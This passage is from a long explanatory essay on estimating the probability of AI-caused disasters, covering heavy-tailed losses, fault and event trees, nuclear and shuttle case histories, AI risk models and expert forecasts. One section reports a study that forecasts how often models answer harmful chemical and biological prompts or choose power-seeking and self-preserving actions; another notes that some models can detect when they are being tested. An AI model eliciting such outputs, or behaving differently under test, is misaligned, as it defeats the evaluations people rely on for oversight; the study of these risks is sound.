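A panel that Congress commissioned after the crashes made the same criticism of the FAA's general method. The National Academies' *Evaluation of the Transport Airplane Risk Assessment Methodology* (2022) found that the FAA's guidance dealt only with single best estimates of risk. Engineers sometimes varied one input at a time but did not work out the combined effect of all the uncertain inputs. The FAA had no documented process for independent review, and it refused to discuss the MAX analysis with the panel. The panel acknowledged that comparing the results with operating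 experience is usually not feasible when a design is new or a fault is rare.

FAA officials and Boeing defended their decisions. A spokesman says in ProgramBusiness' *FAA Knew Boeing's 737 MAX Was Risky but Allowed Flights* that such analyses tend to overstate risk because they are conservative. Boeing told FlightGlobal that its own analysis agreed with the FAA's. HSToday reports that the Transportation Department's inspector general later found that the FAA's steps after the accidents broadly followed its usual risk-assessment process, which suggests that the process itself was part of the problem.

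Polek (2019), in *737 Max Certification Process Will Run into 2020*, reported that the committee's chair, Peter DeFazio, called the FAA's analysis "correct". The FAA was right that more planes would crash if Boeing left the software alone, and that was enough to justify a fix. But its estimate of the crash rate was almost certainly too low, and whether people could safely fly before the fix depended on that rate. Nobody can ever check the estimated lifetime total of crashes, because regulators grounded the fleet and Boeing changed the software.

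### From small accidents to large ones

The FAA could assume that a MAX crash would kill everyone on board, so it mainly had to project the number of crashes. Forecasting event A also requires an estimate of how large accidents will be. Accidents that kill one person are much more common than accidents that kill 50, so a forecaster may have to estimate the frequency of the larger accidents from that of the smaller ones.

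Losses from some kinds of disaster have a heavy tail, meaning that a few extreme events make up much of the total. A common model for such losses is a power law. Among accidents that kill at least one person, the share that kill at least x people is

x^(−α)

where α is called the tail exponent. A smaller α means a heavier tail. If α is 1, accidents with at least 50 deaths are 50 times rarer than accidents with at least one. If α is 2, they are 50², or 2,500, times rarer.

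Suppose that AI systems cause ten fatal accidents a year from 2027 to 2035, or 90 in all. The forecast for an accident with at least 50 deaths then depends almost entirely on the exponent:

| Tail exponent | How much rarer than a fatal accident | Expected number in nine years | Chance of at least one |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50 times | 1.8 | 83% |
| 1.5 | 354 times | 0.25 | 22% |
| 2 | 2,500 times | 0.036 | 3.5% |

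We cannot tell from a short record which row applies. The standard error of the usual estimate of α is roughly α divided by the square root of the number of accidents. With 20 accidents and an estimate of 1.5, the 95% range runs from about 0.84 to 2.16. An accident with 50 deaths could then be from 27 to 4,600 times rarer than a fatal accident.

The power law that fits small accidents may also not extend to large ones. With driverless taxis, for example, single-car crashes will quickly become rarer as the number of deaths rises above four or five, and a curve fitted to those crashes would not account for a faulty update that affected the whole fleet.

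Extreme value theory is the branch of statistics used to extrapolate from the largest observed events to even larger ones. For a wide range of processes, the largest values tend towards one of three known patterns, whatever the ordinary values look like. Statisticians therefore fit a curve to the largest values alone and extend it. In *Tail Risk of Contagious Diseases* (2020), Cirillo and Taleb used a version of this method on 2,500 years of pandemic deaths and found an extremely heavy tail. Records of AI accidents cover a far shorter period, so the method has much less data to work with.

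### The dispute over point forecasts

Some statisticians think that heavy tails make certain forecasts worthless. Taleb, Bar-Yam and Cirillo (2020), in *On Single Point Forecasts for Fat-Tailed Variables*, object to forecasts that give a single number, such as the expected death toll of a pandemic. We can estimate an average from past events only if the average of the record settles as the record grows, which never happens when the tail exponent is 1 or less.

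When α = 1, for example, events that kill 100 to 200 people are half as common as events that kill 50 to 100, but twice as deadly. Each doubling in size therefore adds the same amount to the average, so the average grows without limit. Real death tolls cannot exceed the world's population, but an average that depends on events close to that limit is not much use to a forecaster with a few decades of data.

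For exponents between 1 and 2, the average exists, but estimating it may take more observations than anyone has. Taleb and his co-authors calculate that at an exponent of about 1.13, an average of 10¹⁴ observations is only as reliable as an average of 30 observations of a normally distributed variable. As a rule of thumb, they treat any variable with an exponent of 2.5 or less as impossible to forecast in practice.

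Taleb and his co-authors still think we can learn something from the tail. Its exponent can be fairly stable, and Dutch engineers use extreme value methods to build dykes for the highest seas they can expect rather than the average sea. Taleb and his co-authors also accept that people can forecast the probability that an event will exceed some threshold, but they consider such probabilities essentially useless for managing risk. They dismiss tournaments of "superforecasters", people with a proven record of accurate short-range forecasts, as a "masquerade".

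Philip Tetlock, the psychologist behind much of the research on superforecasters, replied with Lu and Mellers in *False Dichotomy Alert* (2022) that the tournaments were never meant to measure extreme risks. The organisers chose questions that would soon be settled and whose outcomes experts thought had a probability between 10% and 90%. Tetlock and his co-authors also argued that a precautionary policy depends on probabilities, even if nobody states them. Taleb's side agreed that some claims of risk are frivolous, but we could not tell which ones to ignore without judging how likely each is. Without such judgements, anyone with a frightening enough story could block genetically modified crops or the Large Hadron Collider.

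Tetlock and his co-authors also conceded that there were sound statistical reasons to expect their methods for improving forecasts to help less and less as events became rarer, and that nobody knew at what point they would stop helping.

Taleb, Richman and colleagues (2023), in *The Probability Conflation*, answered that the probability of crossing a threshold is a poor guide to the harm beyond it. If P is the probability of an event with at least K deaths, and the tail follows a power law with α above 1, the expected number of deaths from such events is

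K × P × α/(α − 1)

If an event with at least 50 deaths has a 10% chance of occurring, the expected number of deaths is 10 with an exponent of 2 and 55 with an exponent of 1.1. It grows without limit as the exponent approaches 1. Two forecasters could therefore agree exactly on the probability of event A and disagree enormously about how much society should spend to prevent it.

Tetlock's side has the better argument about forecasting whether event A will happen by 2035. Event A has a fixed threshold, so it has a probability however heavy the tail is, and a government deciding what to prepare for needs some idea of that probability. But Taleb's side is right that even with a perfect forecast of event A, we would know little about how many people would die.

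### From a thousand prompts to a hundred thousand

Companies that release language models also have to extrapolate, because they might test a model on a thousand prompts and then release it to people who send billions. In *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025) used extreme value theory to estimate what a small test will miss. Most of them worked at the AI company Anthropic, and they tested its Claude models.

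A model's answers to the same prompt vary, so a prompt that it nearly always refuses may still get a harmful answer once in a million tries. Jones and colleagues called the chance of a harmful answer the prompt's elicitation probability. Much of the risk comes from the few prompts with the highest probabilities, and a larger collection of prompts will usually include some with even higher ones.

To estimate how much worse the worst prompt would be in a much larger collection, they converted each elicitation probability p into a score, −log(−log p). They then fitted a straight line relating the ten highest scores in the test to the logarithm of the number of prompts, and extended it to the size of the larger collection.

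For example, suppose that the worst prompt in 100 has an elicitation probability of 10⁻⁶ and the worst in 1,000 has one of 10⁻⁴. The exponent has shrunk in size by a third, from 6 to 4. If the straight-line trend continues, it shrinks by another third with each tenfold increase in prompts, to 2.67 at 10,000 and 1.78 at 100,000. The worst of 100,000 prompts should get a harmful answer about once in 60 tries, even though no prompt in the test did so more than once in 10,000.

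Jones and colleagues tested the method on prompts asking how to make 19 dangerous chemical and biological substances. When they used 900 prompts to forecast the worst of 90,000, their forecasts were within a factor of ten of the true probability 86% of the time. Across all combinations of models and test sizes, the figure was 72%. Their forecasts were too low 34% of the time, compared with 72% for a simpler method that fitted a bell curve to all the scores. Forecasts that are too low are the dangerous ones because they make a model look safer than it is.

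Most of these tests measured the probability of one particular harmful sentence. In a smaller, more realistic test, the researchers sampled whole answers and checked them for key words. In 75% of cases, they correctly predicted whether the worst prompt would succeed more than half the time. They also forecast how often a model would choose power-seeking or self-preserving actions in multiple-choice questions, but a model may act differently when it isn't choosing from a list.

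Accuracy within a factor of ten is enough to show a company which behaviours need more work before release. It is less helpful for judging whether a risk is acceptable, since a forecast of 1% could mean anywhere from 0.1% to 10%. The forecasts also covered at most 1,000 times as many prompts as the test. Jones and colleagues expect the line to continue to billions of prompts, but they lacked the resources to check.

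The test prompts and "deployment" prompts also came from the same source, but real attackers change their prompts when the first ones fail, and ordinary users find new uses for a model. The ten highest scores can also vary a lot from one test set to another. A harmful answer is only one step in the chain of failures leading to event A, so a forecaster would also need the probability that someone acts on the answer and that nobody stops them.

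### What incident counts show

A seemingly simpler approach is to count each year's entries in public databases of AI incidents and extend the trend. Yampolskiy (2018), in *Predicting future AI failures from historic examples*, collected reported AI failures in what he described as the first attempt at a public data set. He predicted that failures would steadily become more frequent and more serious.

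The number of incidents in a database depends on reporting as well as on safety:

reported incidents = exposure × failure rate × share of failures reported

If the use of AI triples, the failure rate per use halves and the share of failures reported doubles, the database will grow three times as fast. Someone who looked only at the number of reports might conclude that AI had become three times as dangerous, even though the failure rate had halved.

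Reporting can change because journalists take more interest, because a new law requires companies to disclose failures, or because the people running a database widen their definition of an incident. Exposure data are also often missing, including for US driverless-car companies other than Waymo, so outsiders cannot turn incident counts into rates.

Yampolskiy's prediction that AI failures would become more frequent was therefore likely to come true as long as people used AI much more each year, even if the systems improved. He gave no failure rate per use, so a higher count would not show that AI had become less safe.

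His prediction about seriousness could also come true without any system becoming more dangerous. When losses follow a power law with exponent α, the largest of n accidents tends to grow in proportion to n^(1/α). A database with 100 times as many accidents will have a worst accident about ten times as large if α is 2, and about 100 times as large if α is 1. The growth is unlikely to be steady, because the record may stand for years until one event far exceeds it.

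A fairer measure of seriousness is the share of incidents above a fixed threshold, such as ten deaths. That share will still fall if people report more minor incidents, so it is safer to count only the serious ones and divide by exposure. People rarely overlook deaths, but they may not know that software played a part. In the first days after the Lion Air crash, someone keeping a list of deaths caused by autonomous systems could easily have left out all 189 victims, because Boeing had not yet told most pilots that MCAS existed.

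## Calculating a disaster's probability from a chain of failures

Event B has no base rate, but there are records of some of the smaller failures that would lead to it. Software companies know roughly how often their tests miss a fault, and phone companies know how often their networks go down. Engineers can estimate the chance of each smaller failure and combine the estimates into a probability for the disaster.

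Engineers use two kinds of diagram to calculate a disaster's probability from a chain of failures. A fault tree starts with the disaster, or with the failure of one safeguard, and works back to the combinations of smaller failures that could cause it. An event tree starts with an initial failure, such as a burst pipe, and works forward, splitting in two at each safeguard depending on whether it works. Engineers often use an event tree to map the whole sequence and fault trees to calculate the chance that each safeguard fails.

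### A small tree for event B

When two failures, F and G, must both happen, the probability is

P(F and G) = P(F) × P(G given F)

If F makes G no more or less likely, the two failures are independent and we can simply multiply their separate probabilities. When either failure is enough, it is easier to start from the chance that neither happens. For independent failures,

P(F or G) = 1 − (1 − P(F)) × (1 − P(G))

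When both probabilities are small, the answer is close to their sum.

Suppose a taxi company can order its whole fleet to stop. The fleet keeps driving if staff don't recognise the problem in time, or if the order doesn't reach the cars. The cars listen on two phone networks, so the order gets lost only if both are down. All the numbers are invented. If each network has a 1 in 10 chance of being down, both are down 1 time in 100. If staff also miss the problem 1 time in 100, the chance that the fleet keeps driving is 1 − 0.99 × 0.99, or about 1 in 50.

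That small fault tree supplies the last step of an event tree for event B:

- US companies release 50 updates in 2029, and 1 in 100 contains a fault that could cause fatal crashes, so we expect 0.5 dangerous updates.
- The company's tests miss the fault (1 in 10).
- A trial on a few cars misses it too (1 in 10).
- A separate emergency-braking system fails to prevent the crashes (1 in 20).
- Nobody stops the fleet before 50 people in one city have died (1 in 50).

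Multiplying the five numbers gives 0.000005, or a 1 in 200,000 chance of event B. The tree also gives the chance of less serious outcomes. For example, a dangerous update should get past both the tests and the trial about once in 200 years. If one got past them every few months, the company would know that its numbers were wrong long before 50 people had died.

### One cause, several failures

The calculation treats the safeguards as independent, but a single cause can defeat several of them at once, which engineers call common-cause failure. Suppose that 1 in 20 dangerous faults appears only when a power cut turns off a city's traffic lights. The tests and the trial will both miss such a fault unless someone thought to include a power cut. Say there is a 1 in 10 chance that a large city has such a power cut before a later update happens to remove the fault. The power cut also disables many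 phone masts, so the chance that nobody stops the fleet in time rises from 1 in 50 to 1 in 2.

| Step | Ordinary faults | Power-cut faults |
|---|---|---|
| Expected dangerous updates in 2029 | 0.475 | 0.025 |
| Tests miss the fault | 1 in 10 | Certain |
| Trial misses the fault | 1 in 10 | Certain |
| A city has a power cut | Not needed | 1 in 10 |
| Emergency braking fails | 1 in 20 | 1 in 20 |
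| Nobody stops the fleet in time | 1 in 50 | 1 in 2 |
| Chance of event B | 1 in 210,000 | 1 in 16,000 |

The total is now about 1 in 15,000, 13 times the original answer, and more than 90% of it comes from a twentieth of the faults. An engineer who never thought of a power cut would have had no reason to doubt the first answer, and in experiments, people rarely noticed how much a fault tree left out. The even chances invented earlier for event B's details gave about 1 in 650, more than 20 times the new total.

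Real safeguards have failed together in this way. In March 2011 the tsunami knocked out 12 of the Fukushima nuclear plant's 13 backup diesel generators at once. Raju (2014), in *Estimating the frequency of nuclear accidents*, gives each generator a hypothetical 1 in 10 chance of failing in a given year. If they failed independently, 12 of them would fail together about once in 100 billion years. But if just 1 in 100 of each generator's failures came from something that struck them all, such as a flood, that alone would disable them about once in 1,000 years.

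The event that starts an accident can also weaken the defences against it, as the power cut does in the taxi example. In *Is Core Damage Frequency an Informative Risk Metric?*, Wortman, Kee and Kannan (2021) argue that standard nuclear calculations cannot account for this dependence and therefore tend to come out too low.

### The Reactor Safety Study

The nuclear industry gave the method its first large test. Raju recounts that as early as 1966, General Electric put the chance of a catastrophic reactor failure at one in a million per year, reasoning that each of three major subsystems would fail only once in 100 years. In 1972 the US Atomic Energy Commission (AEC) asked Norman Rasmussen, a nuclear engineer at MIT, for a more careful estimate. One AEC adviser wondered whether they dared attempt it, according to the American Nuclear Society's *The origins of The Reactor Safety Study*. The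 Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), which took over from the AEC as regulator, later acknowledged in *The Reactor Safety Study* (2011) that some AEC officials had hoped fault trees would prove reactors safe.

The NRC's *Reactor Safety Study* (1975), usually known by its report number, WASH-1400, took sixty people three years. By then, US reactors of the kind it covered had run for about 200 reactor-years without a core melt, in which the fuel overheats and melts. By the rule of three, that record could rule out only rates above about 1 in 67 per reactor-year. Using trees, Rasmussen's team estimated the rate at 1 in 20,000 per reactor-year and judged its accident probabilities accurate to within about a factor of five. For 100 reactors, the team put the chance of an accident killing 1,000 or more people at one in a million per year, the same as the chance of a meteorite killing that many.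 The team accepted that it could not prove it had included every possible accident, but thought it unlikely that it had missed one that mattered much.

Critics attacked the figures, and the NRC appointed a review group under the physicist Harold Lewis. Lewis, Budnitz and colleagues (1978), in *Risk Assessment Review Group Report to the U.S. Nuclear Regulatory Commission*, called the method sound but could not tell whether 1 in 20,000 was too high or too low. Rasmussen's team had made the estimate too high by giving operators no credit for improvising in an emergency, as they had during a 1975 fire at the Browns Ferry plant in Alabama. The team had also treated common-cause failures inadequately, which may have made the estimate too low. The reviewers were sure only that the error bounds were "greatly understated". They added that a fault tree can never be complete in a mathematical sense,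 so any answer from one is open to revision.

Some in the industry thought the study's estimate was too high instead. Science Applications, Inc.'s *Comparison of the EPRI and Lewis Committee Review* argues that the average estimate was probably 12 times too high. It also argues that the error bars were 13 times too small, so both sides agreed that the study had claimed too much precision.

In January 1979 the NRC withdrew its endorsement of the study's executive summary. It told Congress that it no longer regarded the overall risk figure as reliable, though it still supported wider use of the method (Hendrie, 1979). Ten weeks later, a valve stuck open at the Three Mile Island plant in Pennsylvania and coolant drained away. Operators misread the situation and cut back the emergency cooling, and about half the core melted.

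WASH-1400 had identified small coolant leaks and human error as important sources of risk, and Lewis and colleagues had complained that the NRC was giving them too little attention. Rasmussen's team had therefore picked out the right kind of accident, even though its estimate of the overall probability was unreliable.

#### The record since 1975

Later accidents made it possible to compare the calculations with experience, although people disagree about what to count. Raju counts eight reactors with core damage in 15,247 reactor-years up to the end of 2012, or about 1 in 1,900. Counting the three Fukushima meltdowns as one accident reduces the rate to about 1 in 2,500. Rose and Sweeting (2016) calculated 1 in 3,704 and found little or no sign that the industry had learned from its accidents. Visualizing Energy's *What do these charts say about the safety of nuclear reactors?* warns that such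 simple division can overstate the current risk. Still, all three rates are five to ten times WASH-1400's estimate of 1 in 20,000. If that estimate had been right for every reactor in the world, the chance of six or more accidents in Raju's period would have been about 1 in 7,000.

But WASH-1400 covered only water-cooled reactors in the United States. Chernobyl and the two French reactors on Raju's list were graphite reactors, with quite different designs. By the mid-2010s, US plants had run for roughly 4,000 reactor-years with one meltdown. If the probability of a meltdown is 1 in 20,000 per reactor-year, the chance of at least one in that time is 18%, so the US record alone does not show that Rasmussen's team was wrong.

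Raju mainly criticizes the manufacturers of newer reactors. Westinghouse calculated that its AP1000 would have about one core-damage accident per 2 million reactor-years. Raju concludes that the accident record rules out such figures with overwhelming confidence, even if reactors had been getting steadily safer. This conclusion is too strong, because none of the accidents happened at an AP1000 and a new design could be a sudden improvement. But Westinghouse would need about 6 million reactor-years without core damage to confirm its figure from operating experience.

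The gap between calculated and observed frequencies is largest for the most expensive accidents. *Exploring the limits of safety analysis in complex technological systems* (2012) compares calculated frequencies with a database of 99 nuclear events and concludes that the calculations underestimate the frequency of events costing more than $1 billion by a factor of about 100.

After Fukushima, critics also complained that the industry's trees had not predicted the accident. *Probabilistic Risk Assessment and Regulatory Decisionmaking* (Siu, Stutzke and colleagues, 2016) reports that an NRC commissioner thought this complaint misunderstood the models. That was a reasonable objection, since engineers use a tree to weigh many possible accidents, not to predict which one will happen next. But leaving a route to an accident out of the tree amounts to giving it a probability of zero.

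### One shuttle, two probabilities

Even a complete tree depends on the probabilities people assign to its branches. After the space shuttle Challenger broke apart in January 1986, killing its crew of seven, the physicist Richard Feynman asked people at NASA how likely they had thought such a loss was. He reported in *Personal Observations on Reliability of Shuttle* that working engineers put it at about 1 in 100 per flight, while managers put it at 1 in 100,000. He pointed out that at the managers' rate, NASA could launch a shuttle every day for 300 years and expect to lose only one.

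The shuttle's solid-fuel boosters had a usable reference class in the nearly 2,900 earlier flights of solid-fuel rockets, of which 121, or about 1 in 24, had failed. Feynman thought 1 in 50 was a fairer estimate for mature designs and that special care might bring the rate below 1 in 100, but not to 1 in 1,000. Each shuttle had two boosters, which doubled the risk. NASA officials replied that the earlier rockets were uncrewed and that, for a crewed vehicle, the probability of success was "necessarily very close to 1.0". Feynman could not tell whether they meant that the probability was close to 1 or that it ought to be.

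Estimates for the main engines varied just as widely. The manufacturer's engineers gave a failure probability of 1 in 10,000, engineers at NASA's Marshall centre gave 1 in 300, and NASA management again gave 1 in 100,000. An independent engineer thought 1 or 2 in 100 was reasonable.

Managers had also taken past luck as evidence of safety. On earlier flights, hot gas had eroded the rubber rings that sealed the booster joints. In one case the erosion reached a third of the depth at which a ring had failed in an experiment, and NASA officials called this a safety factor of three. Feynman objected that the rings were not supposed to erode at all, so any erosion showed that something was happening that the designers did not understand.

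NASA flew 135 space shuttle missions before retiring the fleet in 2011, and it lost two shuttles, Challenger and Columbia, with all 14 people aboard. The chance of two or more losses would have been about one in a million if the managers' estimate had been right, and 39% if the engineers' estimate of 1 in 100 had been. Few disputes over a disaster's probability are settled this clearly, and this one took 30 years of flights to settle.

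### When the calculation itself may be wrong

Suppose that a scientific report puts the chance of a catastrophe at one in a billion. Strictly, that is the chance if the report's reasoning is sound. Ord, Hillerbrand and Sandberg (2008), in *Probing the Improbable*, argue that the chance of a mistake in the reasoning can matter far more than the figure itself. They write

P(X) = P(X|A)P(A) + P(X|¬A)P(¬A)

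where X is the catastrophe, A means that the argument is sound (not event A), ¬A means that it is flawed, and the vertical bar means "given". Say there is a 1 in 1,000 chance that the argument is flawed and, if it is, a 1 in 1,000 chance of catastrophe. The first term is then just under one in a billion, but the second is one in a million. The true risk is about 1,000 times the report's figure, and almost all of it comes from the possibility that the report is wrong.

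A 1 in 1,000 chance of a serious flaw isn't especially pessimistic. Ord and colleagues cite an estimate that between 1 in 1,000 and 1 in 100 biomedical papers would be retracted if all of them received as much scrutiny as papers in the top journals. The flaw may be in the theory, as when Lord Kelvin calculated that the Earth was 20 to 40 million years old before anyone knew that radioactivity heated it. It may be in the model, as with the 1954 Castle Bravo bomb, whose designers expected 4 to 8 megatons and got 15 because they had neglected one of the reactions. Or it may be a slip in the calculation, such as the mix-up between metric and imperial units that destroyed a NASA Mars probe in 1999.

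Their main case is the fear that a particle collider could destroy the Earth. Before the Relativistic Heavy Ion Collider opened in New York state, physicists considered whether it might create a form of "strange matter" that would convert the whole planet. Cosmic rays cause similar collisions throughout the universe, and one group used the survival of the stars to calculate a risk below 2 in a billion per year. The argument took about 30 steps. Ord and colleagues point out that if each step had a 1 in 10,000 chance of error, the chance of at least one error would be 0.3%, far more than the risk the physicists had calculated.

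Five years after the collider started running, Max Tegmark and Nick Bostrom noticed a flaw in the safety case. The Earth's survival so far is poor evidence of safety, because if it had been destroyed, nobody would be around to notice. They corrected for this and put the risk below one in a trillion per year.

Ord and colleagues then considered the Large Hadron Collider. Destroying the Earth would have killed 6.5 billion people at the time. If society would accept at most 1,000 expected deaths from the experiment, the probability of disaster must be below about 1 in 6.5 million. If there was only a 1 in 10,000 chance that the safety argument was flawed, the experiment would be acceptable only if the chance of disaster, given a flaw, was below 0.15%. They thought it too bold to assume this without further argument.

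The weak point in the reasoning is P(X|¬A), the probability of the disaster if the argument is flawed, because we have no record to estimate it from. A flawed argument can still have a true conclusion. For example, when Tegmark and Bostrom repaired the strange-matter argument, the calculated risk went down.

Another objection is that a mistake could just as easily have made the estimate too high. Ord and colleagues reply that an estimate of one in a billion has far more room to rise than to fall. They also accept that scientists can reduce the danger of a flaw by making several independent arguments. A later study of black holes at the Large Hadron Collider used three: any black hole would evaporate; one that didn't would keep an electric charge, which makes it easier to stop; and if both claims were wrong, the black holes that cosmic rays produce would already have destroyed dense stars.

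The correction matters for event B even with modest numbers. Suppose there is a 10% chance that the taxi tree omits something important, and that the true probability is then 1 in 1,000. The overall probability rises from about 1 in 15,000 to about 1 in 6,200, and most of it now comes from the possibility that the tree is wrong. The same doubt would barely change the 20% to 40% range for event A, because the true probability could be well above or well below that range.

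### Normal accidents

Drawing on Three Mile Island, the sociologist Charles Perrow argued in *Normal Accidents* (1984) that some systems will have serious accidents however carefully people run them. *Artificial Intelligence Accidents Waiting to Happen?* (Bianchi, Cercas Curry and Hovy, 2023) explains his two criteria as complexity, which means that parts can interact in ways nobody expected, and tight coupling, which means that trouble in one part spreads quickly to the others. A university is complex but loosely coupled, since someone else can teach if a professor falls ill. A railway is tightly coupled but fairly simple. A nuclear plant is both complex and tightly coupled, so small failures that are harmless on their own will sooner or later combine into a large one.

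Perrow also warned that extra safeguards can add to the danger because they introduce more parts that can interact. A good example is the 737 MAX's MCAS software, which Boeing added to keep the plane's nose from rising too far.

Bianchi and colleagues apply the theory to AI and conclude that a normal accident is "only a matter of time". They considered the AI systems of the time complex but not yet tightly coupled, since few products connected several models. AI agents that operate other software have since tightened the coupling. Bianchi and colleagues add that AI is easier to obtain than a reactor and that developers release it knowing it works only part of the time.

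Perrow's theory does not give an accident rate, so it cannot be used to predict which system will fail, or when. Even a century without an accident would not contradict it. Airliners are also complex and tightly coupled, yet fatal crashes per flight have fallen enormously since the 1950s. Engineers can still use Perrow's criteria to decide where to look for common-cause failures. The criteria support a general prediction that tightly coupled AI systems will have accidents nobody foresaw, but they add almost nothing to the case for event B in 2029.

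### Multiplying too many cautious guesses

Trees can also make a disaster look too unlikely when the forecaster is reluctant to give any step a high probability. Suppose ten things must happen in turn, and each has a 95% chance once the earlier ones have happened. The chance of all ten is about 60%. A forecaster who won't go above 80% for any step will get about 11% at most. The writer Eliezer Yudkowsky called this the multiple-stage fallacy.

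In a well-known example from August 2015, the election forecaster Nate Silver listed six stages that Donald Trump would have to survive to win the Republican nomination. At even odds for each, Trump's chance came to about 2%. He won the nomination the following year, though one surprise does not prove that 2% was wrong. But a candidate who has survived four stages is probably stronger than people thought, so his chance at the fifth should be well above even.

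Yudkowsky argues that people forget to update each step on the success of the earlier ones, avoid probabilities close to 100%, and overlook other routes to the same result. Forgetting to update is the same mistake as ignoring a common cause, because in both cases the forecaster uses P(G) instead of P(G given F).

One reply is that a long list of requirements does make an outcome less likely, and that the word "fallacy" can become an excuse for ignoring them. A better test is whether each step is necessary and whether its probability takes the earlier steps into account. Every detail of event B is necessary because it is part of the event's definition. Event A can happen in many ways, so even if a forecaster shows that one chain of failures has a 1 in 15,000 chance, the probability of event A also depends on all the other chains, including those nobody has listed.

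The same arithmetic makes it hard to prove that an AI system is safe. If a safety argument needs 20 independent claims to be true and each is 99% certain, the whole argument is only about 82% certain. *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling* (Murray, Barrett and colleagues, 2025) mentions this difficulty and adds that simple ways of combining claims often assume, without good reason, that the claims are independent.

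### Risk models for AI

Regulators have begun asking AI companies for this kind of analysis. California's SB 53 requires developers of the most advanced models to assess the risk of catastrophes, including events that kill more than 50 people. The European Union's code of practice calls for "state of the art" risk modelling but does not define the term, as Jackson, Raman and colleagues (2026) note in *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling*.

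Murray and colleagues offer one of the most detailed methods so far, developed on cyberattacks that use AI. For each type of attack, they estimate the number of attackers, how many attempts each makes per year, the chance that an attempt gets through every necessary step, and the damage if it does. In an invented example, 100 groups each make five attempts a year, succeed 2% of the time and do $10 million of damage per success, for a total of $100 million a year. If AI let them make eight attempts a year and succeed 3% of the time, the total would rise to $240 million. Murray and colleagues call this increase "uplift".

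They take the figures without AI from past attacks where they can. To estimate the uplift, they ask experts how an AI with a given score on a test of hacking skill would change each figure, and they have also tried using language models instead of experts. Each answer comes with a range. A computer picks a random value from each range, multiplies the values, and repeats the process many times. This technique, called Monte Carlo simulation, produces a spread of possible totals, which can be used to estimate the chance that yearly damage exceeds, say, $1 billion.

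Murray and colleagues seem optimistic in believing that the method can support confident claims about the overall risk. The simulation carries forward the uncertainty that experts state, but it cannot include a kind of attack that nobody thought to model, and Rasmussen's team understated its error bounds partly for that reason. Murray and colleagues also say that there is little data on real harm from AI to check the results against. Another framework they describe reports likelihoods only in broad bands, some of which differ by factors of ten or more. That level of precision is probably closer to what the evidence can support.

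Dependence between the steps is a particular problem for AI, because a more capable model may help with all of them at once. Suppose an attack has three steps, each with a chance of success that is equally likely to be 10% or 90%. The average is 50%, so treating the steps as independent gives an overall chance of 12.5%. But if one skill decides all three, the overall chance is either 0.1% or 73%, which averages about 37%. *The Role of Risk Modeling in Advanced AI Risk Management* (Touzet, Papadatos and colleagues, 2025) finds that published work tends to overlook such dependencies. Jackson and colleagues say that most current models assume independence and that this is "rarely justified". Estimating every dependency is hard, since five inputs have 10 pairs and ten inputs have 45.

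Bayesian networks represent some of these dependencies directly. A modeller draws an arrow from each factor to those it affects, then gives each factor a table of its probabilities under every combination of its causes. Each additional yes-or-no cause doubles the size of the table, so a factor with ten needs 1,024 rows, and experts would have to fill in most of them by judgement. A standard network also cannot contain loops, so it is poorly suited to modelling attackers and defenders who keep responding to each other.

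Jackson and colleagues, who drew on a workshop with 22 experts, list several other unsolved problems. Researchers have not agreed which kind of diagram suits which AI risk, and two groups that choose different kinds may be unable to compare their results. Tests of a model's abilities show what it can do, but not how often anyone will use it to cause harm, and some models can detect when they are being tested. Incident records rarely show how AI contributed. Every estimate of uplift compares what attackers can do with AI to what they could have done without it, and the latter will become harder to find out as attackers come to use AI routinely.

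A more basic difficulty is that fault trees work best when engineers can list in advance the ways a machine might fail, which is hard for a general-purpose AI agent that people use for thousands of different jobs. The method suits a driverless taxi much better, because the taxi has one job and a known set of safeguards. The recent AI risk models mostly concern deliberate misuse, and event B is an accident, so a forecaster who wanted a serious probability for it would have to build a new tree and ask experts for many of the numbers.

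## What experts, skilled forecasters and AI models predict

Many of the numbers in a fault tree for event B would have to come from people's judgement. Researchers call collecting these judgements elicitation. They can ask about one branch of the tree or about the whole disaster, and how they ask can greatly change the answer.

### Asking for a number

Forecasters first need clear resolution criteria. In mid-2026 the Forecasting Research Institute asked a panel whether the US, the UK or the EU would restrict the initial public release of an AI system on safety grounds by 2030. Shortly after the survey closed, the US government ordered Anthropic to suspend foreign nationals' access to two of its models. The order did not meet the written criteria because Anthropic had already released the models, though many people would call it a restriction.

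Researchers usually ask for a written reason with each number. In a Delphi study, experts answer anonymously, read one another's reasons, see the spread of answers, and then revise their own if they wish. Anonymity makes it easier to disagree with a famous colleague, and the later rounds clear up disagreements that came only from misreading a definition. But people may also move towards the group's answer just to conform, so close agreement after three rounds does not prove that they are right.

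The choice of how to average forecasters' answers matters most when the event is unlikely. Three members of Samotsvety, a team of skilled forecasters, put the chance of an accidental biological or chemical catastrophe at 10%, 2% and 0.8%. The mean of those answers is 4.3% and the median is 2%. Samotsvety (2024) used the geometric mean, which is the cube root of the three answers multiplied together, and reported 2.6%. The rounded answers given here produce 2.5%.

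A few high answers can raise the mean a lot. If eight experts say 2% and two say 60%, the mean is 13.6% but the median is still 2%. Neither figure alone shows that a fifth of this panel is very worried and the rest are not.

### The expert panel's ninth wave

The most direct forecasts of event A come from the institute's Longitudinal Expert AI Panel, or LEAP. *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025) describes a group of 339 experts from industry, academia and elsewhere who answer new questions every month. The ninth wave ran from 19 May to 10 June 2026 and also included superforecasters and members of the public.

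The Forecasting Research Institute asked experts, superforecasters and members of the public to estimate the probability that an AI-driven event would kill at least 50 people or do at least $100 billion of damage before the end of 2050. The median estimate was 62% among experts, 70% among superforecasters and 35% among the public.

Experts and superforecasters agreed on the timing. If the event happens, both groups gave a 25% chance that it will come by 2031 and a 50% chance that it will come by 2035. For event A, which has the same thresholds and a deadline at the end of 2035, the experts' answers give

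0.62 × 0.5 = 0.31

or 31%. The superforecasters' answers give 35%. Both figures fall inside the range of 20% to 40% that came from past records. That is mildly reassuring, but the forecasters know the same history and may have started from similar base rates, so it would be a mistake to count their answers as fully separate evidence.

The forecasters also considered causes other than accidents. They ranked cyberattacks and infrastructure errors as the most likely causes, ahead of military systems, and ranked deliberate use of AI as a weapon lower, alongside transport accidents. The earlier range came only from records of accidents, so a forecaster would have to lower the 31% to estimate the chance of an accidental event A.

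#### Why 31% is only approximate

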